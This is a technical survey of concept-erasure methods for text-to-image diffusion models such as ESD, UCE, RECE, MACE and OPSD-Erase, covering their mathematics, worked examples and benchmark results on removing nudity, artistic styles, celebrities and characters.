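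The number of steps varies only slightly with the prompt. It is 10 times the sigmoid of 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine similarity between the original and projected embeddings. This gives 5 steps if the projection leaves the embedding's direction unchanged and 7 if the two embeddings are unrelated.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of I2P images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 3.4%, compared with 11.5% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its "max" setting. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1, whereas the "max" setting lowered it to 28.5. When Van Gogh's style was removed, GPT-4o recognised him in 35% of the pictures, down from 95%, but its accuracy for four other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%.

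SAFREE roughly halved unsafe outputs on Stable Diffusion XL and 3 without any adjustment. But it relies on distances between text vectors, so the odd neighbours that Fan and colleagues found for "nude" in T5 could cause errors in some newer models. Long lists are also a problem, because each unrelated phrase adds a dimension to the target subspace. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have only 768 dimensions, so a list of 768 character names could in principle fill the whole space and leave nothing of the marked words.

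### SAeUron: switching off features inside the network

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) intervenes further inside the model, between two blocks of the U-Net. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a dense list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At each of 16 × 16 positions in the image, the autoencoder represents 1,280 activations with 32 active features out of 20,480. Many features match something a person can recognise, such as a rabbit's ears.

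Cywiński and Deja find the features for a target by comparing pictures with and without it. They score each feature by its share of all activation in the pictures with the target, minus its share in the others. They keep only the features with the highest scores, which leaves one for each style and about two for each object.

During generation, the software encodes the activations with the autoencoder. If a chosen feature is more active than its average, the software multiplies it by a negative number, which steers the image away from the target more strongly than setting the feature to zero would. For horses, that number was −20 times the feature's average activation in horse pictures. With an average of 0.1, an activation of 2 would become −4. The software then decodes the features, adds back whatever the autoencoder did not capture, and passes the altered activations to the next block.

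The method's main test was UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles:

| Target | Target gone | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% of styles | 98.1% of objects |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% of objects | 76.8% of styles |

ESD, which fine-tunes the model's weights, removed objects more often than SAeUron (92.2%) but kept only 55.8% of the other objects. SalUn, another fine-tuning method, did better than SAeUron on all three measures for objects.

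An autoencoder trained on half of the styles removed 99.8% of the styles it had seen but only 51.0% of those it had not. This is a concern for anyone who wants to block a whole category, because a developer who trains one on known cartoon characters could expect a similar gap for characters missing from the list. Generation also takes about 10% longer with the autoencoder.

Two later methods try to make the features easier to separate. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that separates the activation patterns of different concepts. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses no autoencoder. It records activations for a prompt with the target and one without it, finds where the two differ, and substitutes the harmless values there during generation.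 On I2P, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 665 to 6, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions dropped by about one point.

### Several prototypes for one theme

Most of these methods represent the target by a single direction or one piece of text. That suits a character like Pikachu better than a category like violence, which can appear as bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot. If these three had perpendicular directions, their average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so steering away from the average would only partly steer away from any of them.

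Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore give a broad theme several directions, called prototypes. They prepare them once for each theme:

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the theme, and a partner for each that keeps the setting but leaves the theme out.
2. The model draws four images for every prompt, with matching random seeds, so that the two sets differ mainly in the theme.
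3. CLIP converts the images to vectors. Subtracting each of the four "without" vectors from each of the four "with" vectors gives 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 in all.
4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the differences into 16 groups. The centre of each group is an image prototype.
5. The diffusion model takes text, not image vectors, so an optimiser adjusts an artificial prompt for each prototype until its CLIP text vector points the same way. These prompts need not correspond to real words.

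When a user types a prompt, the software compares it with all the artificial prompts and picks the nearest. If the similarity reaches a threshold, that prototype supplies ε_neg in the negative-guidance formula. If not, generation runs as usual. A prompt about a street protest could trigger the riot prototype, which would steer the image away from riots but not from blood.

Cai and colleagues put the prototypes for all seven I2P categories into one bank and counted the images that Q16 flagged:

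| I2P category | Unedited | ESD | SAFREE | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 16.7% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 16.1% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| All seven | 35.6% | 12.2% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The overall rate fell sharply, from 35.6% to 5.2%, and the improvement on SAFREE is clear. TRCE, which changes the model's weights, is only half a point behind and did better in two of the three categories shown. The ESD figures come from TRCE's paper rather than a new run.

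These judgements came from Q16 alone, whereas Schramowski and colleagues also used NudeNet to catch explicit images. Nudity that Q16 misses therefore counts as a success here. Q16 also detects inappropriate images in general rather than the theme in question, so it may pass a calm picture of a rifle on a table. It would probably also pass a picture too degraded to show anything recognisable.

The preservation scores are mixed. In the tests with adversarial prompts, the method's images as a whole differed more from the unedited model's than those of SAFREE or ESD did, with an FID of 45.1 compared with 36.3 and 33.3. The method did better at preserving other styles when Cai and colleagues removed those of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was 0.18 for the styles they wanted to keep, compared with 0.33 for the next best method. An automatic rating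 of visual appeal was also the highest of the six methods, at 5.89, but the CLIP score of 29.98 was slightly below SAFREE's 30.46.

They also removed Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Snoopy, using two prototypes for each. The scores for this test measure image quality and fit to the prompt, but not how often the characters still appeared.

The paper lists a setup time of 5.7 seconds, which cannot include generating the example images. A broad theme needs 3,200 of them, which would take almost an hour at the paper's reported speed of one second per image. A developer has to do this setup only once per theme, and generation afterwards is about as fast as with the other methods.

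Cai and colleagues looked up the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary to see what the prototypes had captured. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" were about graffiti, with neighbours such as "mural" and "streetart". One for "harassment" was close to "smiles" and "joyful", and one for "violence" was close to "stadiums" and "cheerleader". A prototype for "shocking" was closest to "nollywood" and "nigerians", though only weakly. A request for a legal mural or a football crowd could therefore trigger the steering. None of the neighbours listed for "violence" is a word for a weapon, so erasing "violence" may not block firearms.

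## Erasing a concept by changing the model's weights

Steering works only while somebody runs the steering code. A developer who plans to publish a model can instead train the network, or edit its weight matrices directly, so that it makes the corrected prediction without that code. Generation then runs at its normal speed, and the downloaded model already includes the change.

### ESD: training on negative guidance

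ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method that most later work uses for comparison. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, began with nearly the same probability as negative guidance. They wanted a picture x to become less likely the better it fits the target c:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Bayes' rule, followed by the usual step from probabilities to noise predictions, turns this into a training target for the edited network:

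ε_new(x_t, c) → ε_u − η(ε_c − ε_u)

Both predictions on the right-hand side come from a frozen copy of the original model. Suppose η is 1 and, at one point of the latent, ε_u is 0.2 and ε_c is 0.5. The target is then 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The words "Van Gogh" raise the original model's prediction by 0.3, and the edited model learns to lower it by 0.3 instead.

Each round of training has three steps:

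1. The edited network partly denoises a random latent with the target's name as the prompt, which gives a half-finished picture x_t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the name and once without any text.
3. The software combines these two predictions into the training target and adjusts the edited network to reduce the squared error.

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds on one latent at a time. The method needs only the name of the concept, not pictures or captions.

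Ordinary guidance strengthens the effect. It normally ties a picture more closely to its prompt, but with an ESD model it pushes the picture further from the target. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model in the example would predict 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. A perfectly trained ESD model would predict 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, if its unconditional prediction has not changed.

The method has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the target's name. ESD-u trains the U-Net's other layers, which help form an object, such as a car, whether or not the prompt mentions it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed features of it from pictures in other painters' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures almost unchanged. They used ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nude images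 never mention nudity. A later comparison supports this choice. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, generated images from the I2P prompts and counted 743 exposed body parts with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 315 with ESD-x and 123 with ESD-u.

In the ESD paper's test of erasing artistic styles, 13 people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists (3.16). ESD-x lowered the average to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

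Objects were harder to erase. Across ten ESD-u models, each trained to erase one class of object, an image classifier still recognised the erased class in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%. For churches the figure was 54.2%, because the edited model often left out the crosses but still drew the building. A larger η erases more but also does more damage to other images. In the nudity test, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and cut the accuracy of ordinary object pictures by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%.

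ESD also learns from one phrase at a time. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) kept ESD's training target but replaced the single text vector with random blends of the vectors for many phrases written by a language model. They also added reference pictures of the concept being erased so that the network could learn to distinguish it from things with a similar shape. In their example, the model should stop generating guns but still generate cameras.

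### Concept ablation: choosing a replacement

ESD trains a model to move away from a concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead. When Lu and colleagues used it to erase 100 celebrities, prompts naming those celebrities often produced pictures without a face.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had the developer name an anchor, the concept that the model should draw in place of the target. They replaced Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, with an ordinary cat, Snoopy with a dog and R2-D2 with a robot. Leaving out a weight for the noise level, training minimises

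‖ε(x_t, "a photo of a cat") − ε_new(x_t, "a photo of Grumpy Cat")‖

Kumari and colleagues erase Grumpy Cat by training the model to make the same predictions for "Grumpy Cat" as for "cat". If the network predicts 0.4 for an ordinary cat at some point of the latent, it should learn to predict 0.4 for Grumpy Cat there too. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, the model generates 1,000 pictures from them, and the software makes a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". The software then adds noise to a cat picture and compares the model's predictions for the two prompts. Because the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training could also change what the model draws for "cat" alone, so they also train on ordinary pairs of cat pictures and cat prompts at the same time. The process takes about five minutes per concept.

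They also tried two simpler methods. First, they labeled ordinary cat pictures "Grumpy Cat" and continued the usual training, which worked but took longer and did more harm to related concepts. Second, they trained the network to be as bad as possible at predicting the noise in pictures of the target, and with enough training that model drew noise.

Changing only the text embedding removed the target at least as well as changing the cross-attention layers, but it was less robust, because a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring the target back.

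The method can also stop a model from copying individual training pictures. For eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce a memorised image, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. But the method can miss related names that aren't among its targets. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the model could still paint *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the title. They could fix this by also targeting the title, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

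### UCE: computing the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires no training. Each cross-attention layer in a U-Net multiplies the fixed text vectors by the matrices W_K and W_V, so one can specify the desired outputs and solve for the matrix that comes closest to producing them.

Take either matrix and call the original version W_old. Let E be the list of targets c_i, each with an anchor a_i, and let P be the list of concepts c_j to preserve. A target should produce its anchor's old output, v_i = W_old a_i, and a preserved concept should produce its own old output. The total squared error is

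L(W) = Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ_E (W c_i − v_i) c_iᵀ + Σ_P (W c_j − W_old c_j) c_jᵀ = 0

Moving everything that contains W to one side gives

W (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ) = Σ_E v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the closed-form edit:

W = (Σ_E v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

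The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Few developers have that many concepts to list, so UCE adds one artificial preserved vector along each axis. These vectors also limit changes in unlisted directions. The software solves the formula for the keys and values in the cross-attention layers in less than a minute total.

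UCE did better than ESD-u on the same ten object classes, even without a list of concepts to preserve. The classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of pictures with UCE, compared with 12.6% with ESD-u. Erasing many concepts is harder, and in the UCE paper's tests general image quality collapsed somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists.

### A worked edit in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show how erasing and preserving can conflict. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

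Let W_old be the identity matrix, so that every concept's output equals its own vector. The target is (1, 0). The vector (0, 1) is both the anchor and the only preserved concept. The first bracket in the formula then comes to [[0, 0], [1, 1]], where each inner pair is a row, and the second is the identity. The new matrix is therefore

W = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

It maps the target exactly to the anchor and leaves the anchor unchanged. But it also maps a neighbour at (0.8, 0.6), which the developer did not list, to (0, 1.4). The neighbour loses the component it shared with the target, and its other component more than doubles.

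The obvious remedy is to add the neighbour to the preserve list. The second bracket becomes [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 1.36]], and the solution changes to

W = [[0.32, 0.24], [0.68, 0.76]]

| Concept | Original output | After the first edit | With the neighbour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| Anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.40, 1.00) |

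The neighbour gets back half of its lost first component, but the target keeps 0.32 of its own, and the anchor, which had none, gains 0.24. No matrix could meet all three requirements, because the neighbour equals 0.8 times the target plus 0.6 times the anchor, and its output must be the same mixture of their outputs. The formula can only spread the error across all three concepts, which reduces the total squared error from 1.28 to 0.64.

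With 768 dimensions, erasure and preservation conflict less, since most preserved concepts have some direction of their own. They still conflict when a neighbour's vector overlaps strongly with the target's, as the vectors for "donkey" and "horse" may well do. A developer can weight the erasure terms more or less heavily than the preservation terms, but this only shifts error from one to the other.

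Several variants change where or how the edit applies. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes *LocoEdit* as changing only the layers and attention heads most responsible for the target. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the closed-form update and aims for a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

### RECE: repeating the edit

The second matrix in the example has an inverse, so some input other than the target's own vector still produces the target's original output. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found the same kind of weakness in real models. After a UCE edit, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but the model could still produce nudes from a different text vector.

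Their method, RECE, finds such a vector after each edit, adds it to the erase list and applies the UCE formula again. The search also has a closed-form solution, so the whole process takes about three seconds. Gong and colleagues used three rounds for nudity and one for an artist's style. In their first attempts, erasing the extra vectors badly damaged pictures of unrelated things, so they added a penalty that keeps each new vector short. Erasing a short vector changes the matrix less.

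On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 646 in the original model to 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell slightly, from 31.26 with UCE to 30.95 with RECE. This is a good result for three seconds of computation, though RECE fixes only the failures that its own search finds.

### MACE: many concepts at once

Lu and colleagues designed MACE (mass concept erasure) to remove up to 100 concepts from one model. They began with a problem that UCE does not address, which is that a text encoder mixes information between words. In "a photo of a puppy", the vectors for the other words also contain information about the puppy. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one that marks the end of the text, the model still drew a puppy.

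MACE therefore works in three stages:

1. A closed-form edit cleans the surrounding words. For the target "airplane", it maps the keys and values of the other words in the prompt to those they would have if the prompt contained "sky" instead. The word "airplane" itself does not change yet.
2. The software trains a separate LoRA for each target. A LoRA is a small add-on to a weight matrix, built from two narrow matrices, so it has few numbers to train. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, a segmentation model marks where the target is, and 50 training steps weaken the attention between the target's words and that region.
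3. A second closed-form edit merges all the LoRAs into one set of matrices. It looks for weights that reproduce each LoRA's output on its own target and the original output on ordinary captions.

The second stage concentrates on later denoising steps. Early in generation, a portrait of Bill Clinton looks much like a portrait of any other man, so training on early steps to erase Clinton could also affect portraits of Bill Murray. Miao, Fang and colleagues extended this idea in *SDErasure*. They found that each concept depends on a few critical steps, and trained only on those that a diffusion-based classifier identified for the target concept.

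Lu and colleagues tested MACE by erasing 100 celebrities while trying to keep 100 others. A face detector recognised 4.3% of the pictures of erased people, down from 96.5%, and 84.6% of the pictures of the others, down from 93.9%. When they instead combined the LoRAs by simple averaging and left out the focus on later steps, recognition fell to 0.1% for the erased people, but also to 32.2% for the others.

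They also erased each of ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, birds and cats, from a separate copy of the model and used CLIP to classify the pictures. These are the average shares that still showed the erased class:

| Method | Prompt uses the class name | Prompt uses a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.6% | 83.6% |
| Concept ablation | 98.3% | 83.4% |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% |
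| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% |

All the methods in the table except ESD-u kept the other nine classes above 97%. The order of the closest rows is somewhat uncertain, since Lu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. But concept ablation hardly worked in this test, although Kumari and colleagues had used it to remove Grumpy Cat and Snoopy. It may work better on a single character than on a whole class such as "airplane", because a character has an obvious anchor in the broader class it belongs to.

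### AdvUnlearn: training against difficult prompts

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which searches during training for inputs that still bring out the target and trains the model to erase the target for those inputs as well. AdvUnlearn takes far more computation than RECE because it has to search and train in many small steps, while RECE's search involves only a few matrices and has an exact solution.

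This kind of training considerably damaged ordinary pictures at first. To remedy this, the researchers required the edited model to stay close to the original on a set of harmless prompts. They also moved the edit from the U-Net to the text encoder, which improved both resistance to difficult prompts and the quality of ordinary pictures. Like other edited encoders, this one can be reused in compatible models, but a user with open weights can just as easily restore the original.

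*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on I2P prompts that lead to sexual content. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an unsafe picture for 34.7% of them, compared with 8.2% after UCE, 7.1% after MACE, 6.3% after RECE and 1.7% after AdvUnlearn. But AdvUnlearn also lowered the model's CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.0 to 28.9, while RECE lowered it only to 30.8.

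All these methods change what happens when certain text enters the model. VisualErase starts from pictures instead. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, took images that contain the target and used image editing to make a matching copy of each without it, for example by adding clothes to a nude. Let z_t be the noisy latent of the first picture, α and σ the shares of picture and noise in it, and z_ref the clean latent of the edited copy. The network learns to predict

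(z_t − α z_ref) / σ

This is the noise it would have to remove from the first picture to arrive at the second. Xiang and colleagues trained the network to do this both with the picture's prompt and with an empty one, so that what it learned would not depend on a particular word. With ordinary prompts for Van Gogh, a style classifier recognised his style in 76% of the original model's pictures and in none of the edited model's. AdvUnlearn also reached zero on this test, and ESD reached 2%. Xiang and colleagues claim an advantage for their method in tests that try to recover the style by other means.

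### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX and Z-Image

Researchers designed most of these methods for a U-Net that predicts noise. ESD's original code doesn't work with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching and predicts velocities, but the method can be adapted by training the network to predict a negatively guided velocity. Zheng and colleagues built such a version for their own comparison, although *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. UCE has a more basic problem with the newest models, because its formula needs text vectors that stay fixed from layer to layer.

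EraseAnything, the predecessor of Fan and colleagues' EraseAnything++, trains LoRAs in FLUX for two nested goals. The inner goal is to suppress the target concept, partly by weakening the attention between its words and the image, and the outer goal is to preserve unrelated concepts.

OPSD-Erase addresses a mismatch between training and generation. Concept ablation trains on noisy versions of pictures that the original model drew. Once the edit takes effect, the model passes through different half-finished pictures on its way from noise to image, which it wasn't trained on. Zheng and colleagues measured the gap between the model's next step and the desired step on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gap grew for concept ablation as generation moved away from the original model's path, and remained sizeable throughout for UCE.

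Their solution is to train on the pictures that the edited model itself passes through, which machine-learning researchers call on-policy training. To replace cats with dogs, the procedure is as follows:

1. The current version of the edited model generates a picture of a cat in ten steps, and the software saves every intermediate latent x_j.
2. At each x_j, the frozen original model computes its next step for the same prompt with "dog" in place of "cat".
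3. The software adjusts the edited model so that its own next step for "cat" comes closer to that step.
4. For prompts that have nothing to do with cats, the edited model has to match the original model's step for the same prompt.

If μ(x, prompt) is the latent after the next step, the erasure loss is

½ Σ_j ‖μ_new(x_j, "cat") − μ_old(x_j, "dog")‖²

In a flow-matching model, μ is x_j plus the velocity times the step length. The two x_j terms cancel, so the loss compares velocities. In a noise-predicting model, the same formula compares noise predictions with a different scaling factor, so one method works for both families. Training adjusts only LoRAs in the attention layers.

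The most demanding test removed ten everyday objects from Z-Image, an open flow-matching model, in a single training run. Each object had its own anchor, such as apples for bananas, flashlights for candles, bicycles for motorcycles and swords for umbrellas. A vision-language model found the objects in 76% to 100% of the original model's pictures, depending on the object, and in none of the pictures after OPSD-Erase. After the adapted ESD, it still found them in between 3% (snowmen) and 50% (umbrellas) of the pictures.

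Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the models handled prompts that did not mention an erased object:

| Measure | Original Z-Image | Adapted ESD | OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (right objects, numbers, colours and positions) | 61.2 | 15.2 | 60.1 |
| DPG (long, detailed prompts) | 86.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| CLIP score | 28.5 | 23.4 | 28.5 |
| PickScore (predicted human preference) | 82.5 | 77.3 | 82.3 |
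| HPSv2 (predicted human preference) | 28.7 | 24.3 | 28.4 |

OPSD-Erase stayed close to the original model on all five measures, which is impressive for ten simultaneous erasures. However, Zheng and colleagues wrote the ESD version themselves, and its collapse on GenEval may be due more to that version than to ESD itself. The test used 100 prompts per object in the style of the training prompts, so a score of zero can't rule out a true rate of 1% or 2%. None of the five measures focuses on related concepts, such as lynxes after cats are erased.

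Rewording the prompts made little difference in a separate test that erased only cats. On 200 prompts with new vocabulary and sentence structure, half of them in Chinese, the checker found a cat in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 52% for the adapted ESD. The ten objects could also be erased one after another. After the tenth update, all ten were still gone and the GenEval score was 61.6. Erasing concepts one after another would be useful to a developer whose list of blocked characters keeps growing.

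Broad themes were harder to remove than objects. With the seven I2P categories as the target, the Q16 classifier flagged 4.1% of Z-Image pictures, down from 12.2%, and GenEval fell from 61.2 to 55.2. The adapted ESD reduced the flagged share to 1.3%, but it scored only 14.5 on GenEval, so the reduction probably came largely from the model losing its ability to follow prompts.

Training also takes longer than with concept ablation, because the model has to generate new pictures throughout. The method also depends on well-chosen anchors. For example, a developer who also wanted to block weapons would not choose swords as the anchor for umbrellas.

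### Erasure in released models

Of the developers discussed so far, Black Forest Labs comes closest to reporting that it erases concepts before release. It fine-tuned FLUX.2 to suppress certain concepts, which is concept erasure as defined here, though the fine-tuning targeted sexual content, not characters or logos.

Erasure can limit what users of an open model generate only if the developer applies it before the first release and never publishes the unedited weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in most of these experiments, has been available for download since 2022, so anyone can use the original instead of an edited copy.

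Adobe Research staff helped develop concept ablation, and *OPSD-Erase* has two lead authors, both affiliated with the Chinese technology company Ant Group. Neither paper reports that a company used its method in a product. Black Forest Labs describes the purpose of its fine-tuning but not the training objective, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles ESD, concept ablation or something else, or which of the published weaknesses it might share.

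## Extending erasure from one concept to a whole category

Most erasure methods take a name, such as "Snoopy" or "cat", and change what the model draws for it. A developer who wants to block "copyrighted characters" can erase the category's name or erase its members from a list. Erasing the category's name often leaves the model able to draw the members, while erasing a long list of members tends to damage the model's ability to draw other things.

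### Why erasing "vehicle" can leave "bicycle"

A text-to-image model stores no rule that a bicycle is a vehicle. Its text encoder turns the two words into two vectors, and an edit aimed at one word affects the other only to the extent that their vectors overlap.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, give a formula that makes this clear for closed-form edits such as UCE's. They write the change that one edit makes to a weight matrix as

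Δ = α βᵀ

α is the direction in which the edit moves the layer's output, and β determines which inputs trigger it. For a text vector c, the output changes by α(βᵀc), so βᵀc sets the size of the change. Suppose an edit replaces vehicles with trees, and βᵀc is 1 for "vehicle", 0.7 for "car" and 0.2 for "bicycle" (invented values). The output for "bicycle" then moves only a fifth as far as the output for "vehicle", so the model will probably still draw bicycles. In practice, Saha and colleagues found that the further a member of the erase set was from the target, the more often edited models still drew it.

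The overlap may be small because people who caption a photograph of a bicycle rarely call it a vehicle. "Copyrighted character" probably failed as a negative prompt for the same reason.

One remedy is to find the category's members automatically. Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, give the example of a model that no longer draws a "bear" but still draws a "grizzly" or a "polar bear". Their method builds a network from the text encoder's vocabulary, linking words whose vectors are similar enough. It scores words up to two links from the target, with scores that decrease with distance, and keeps the eight highest. It then deletes any word in the user's prompt that overlaps too strongly with this cluster.

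When Han and colleagues used GrOCE to remove Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together, pictures of Pikachu had an FID of exactly 0 compared with the unedited model's. This follows from the design, because if GrOCE deletes nothing from a prompt, the model receives the same text and draws the same picture. The clustering step matters, since without it the FID for other concepts rose to 427 when the target was Snoopy. But GrOCE is still a word filter that generates its own list, so it can't be expected to stop a prompt that describes a character in ordinary words. Eight words would also cover very little of a category with hundreds of members.

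### How a long list of edits adds up

Blocked lists grow over time, as new characters appear and rights holders complain. If a developer edits the same model again for each new entry, the changes add up. After N edits, the output for a prompt c has moved by the sum of all the terms α_i(β_iᵀc), and the squared length of that sum is

Σ_i Σ_j (β_iᵀc)(α_iᵀα_j)(β_jᵀc)

The N terms with i = j are the effects of the individual edits. The other N² − N terms measure how far the edits push in the same direction, and they are zero if all the directions are perpendicular. If each of 100 edits moves the output for an unrelated prompt by 0.02, the total shift is √100 × 0.02 = 0.2 when the directions are perpendicular and 100 × 0.02 = 2 when they are identical.

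Edits that erase members of one category are likely to interfere with each other, because the members are similar and usually share an anchor. For example, every erased celebrity might be replaced with "a person". *HOSE* (2026) likewise predicts little overlap between unrelated targets and interference between related ones. A shared anchor causes a second problem. Each edit can slightly change what the model draws for "person", so the first celebrity's replacement may have degraded by the time the hundredth celebrity is erased. In Wu and colleagues' tests, some methods drew noise for "Tom Cruise" instead of an ordinary man.

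CEASE adds two constraints to a closed-form edit. The first requires every edit to leave the anchor's output unchanged, which means βᵀc = 0 for the anchor. The second applies when CEASE detects interference, and removes from the new edit the main output directions that earlier edits used.

Wu and colleagues erased 100 objects and characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another, and tried to keep 100 others. CLIP then had to pick the right name for each picture from all 200:

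| Method | Erased concepts recognised | Other concepts recognised | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.2% | 78.6% | 26.5 |
| ESD | 28.9% | 27.7% | 21.8 |
| Concept ablation | 1.8% | 2.5% | 19.1 |
| UCE | 1.2% | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| RECE | 1.0% | 0.0% | 13.5 |
| SPEED | 5.7% | 66.2% | 22.8 |
| CEASE | 11.8% | 71.0% | 25.3 |

The first four methods lost the concepts they were meant to keep along with the targets. SPEED, a newer closed-form method that CEASE builds on, protected most of those concepts by keeping each edit out of the directions they use. But it protects only the concepts listed for preservation, and its score on ordinary captions fell noticeably. CEASE did best at preservation but left twice as many target concepts recognisable as SPEED did.

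This test puts UCE at a disadvantage, because UCE's formula can take a whole list at once. The table is therefore more informative about lists that grow one entry at a time than about lists that are complete from the start.

Protecting the anchor mattered more than separating the directions. When the targets were celebrities, the FID on ordinary captions was 107 with neither constraint, 60 with separate directions only, 49 with a protected anchor only, and 46 with both. The theory doesn't explain everything, though, because UCE produced far worse pictures than CEASE despite causing slightly less interference on ordinary captions by Wu and colleagues' measure.

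### Grouping members under a parent

MACE, the method for mass erasure described earlier, trains a separate LoRA for every target. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, train one for each group of related targets instead. They also try to protect the group's parent, the broader concept to which its members belong. Their method, SuPLoRA, has four steps:

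1. CLIP measures how similar the targets are to each other, a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups, and GPT-4o names a parent for each group. For "jay", "macaw" and "bald eagle", it answers "bird".
2. The software works out which directions in the text space the parent occupies, and sets up the group's LoRA so that it can't respond to them.
3. Training weakens the attention to the targets, as in MACE. Outside the regions where they appear, the model continues its normal training on noise prediction, so that it does not forget how to draw the rest of the picture.
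4. A final calculation merges the LoRAs of all groups into one set of weights.

The protection in the second step is simple algebra. A LoRA changes a layer's output for a text vector h from W h to

W h + A B h

The matrix B extracts a few features from h, and A turns them into a change in the output. SuPLoRA sets B so that B h = 0 for the parent, then freezes B and trains only A. Because B h stays at zero, training A leaves the parent's output at W h.

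In a two-dimensional text space where "bird" is (1, 0) and "macaw" is (0.6, 0.8), if B is the row (0, 1), then B h is 0 for "bird" and 0.8 for "macaw". If training arrives at A = (−1, 0.5), the output for "macaw" changes by (−0.8, 0.4), while the output for "bird" does not change. This guarantee of no change is exact only for each LoRA by itself, because the merged weights are a compromise between all groups and a set of ordinary captions.

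SuPLoRA therefore keeps the parent concept, which suits some categories better than others. A developer who removes Snoopy and Pluto will still want the model to draw cartoon dogs, but one who removes pistols and rifles will want it to stop drawing firearms altogether, and would have to pick a broader parent, such as "equipment".

Tu and colleagues built a benchmark that removes 64 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once: 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual terms. Another 100 objects and 100 celebrities should stay. Before any edit, classifiers recognised 97% of the objects and 87% of the celebrities. Afterwards, the results were as follows:

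| Method | Erased objects recognised | Erased celebrities recognised | Other objects recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score for parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 1.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 22.1 |
| UCE | 7.8% | 9.9% | 47.9% | 73.6% | 24.8 |
| MACE | 9.2% | 6.3% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 25.5 |
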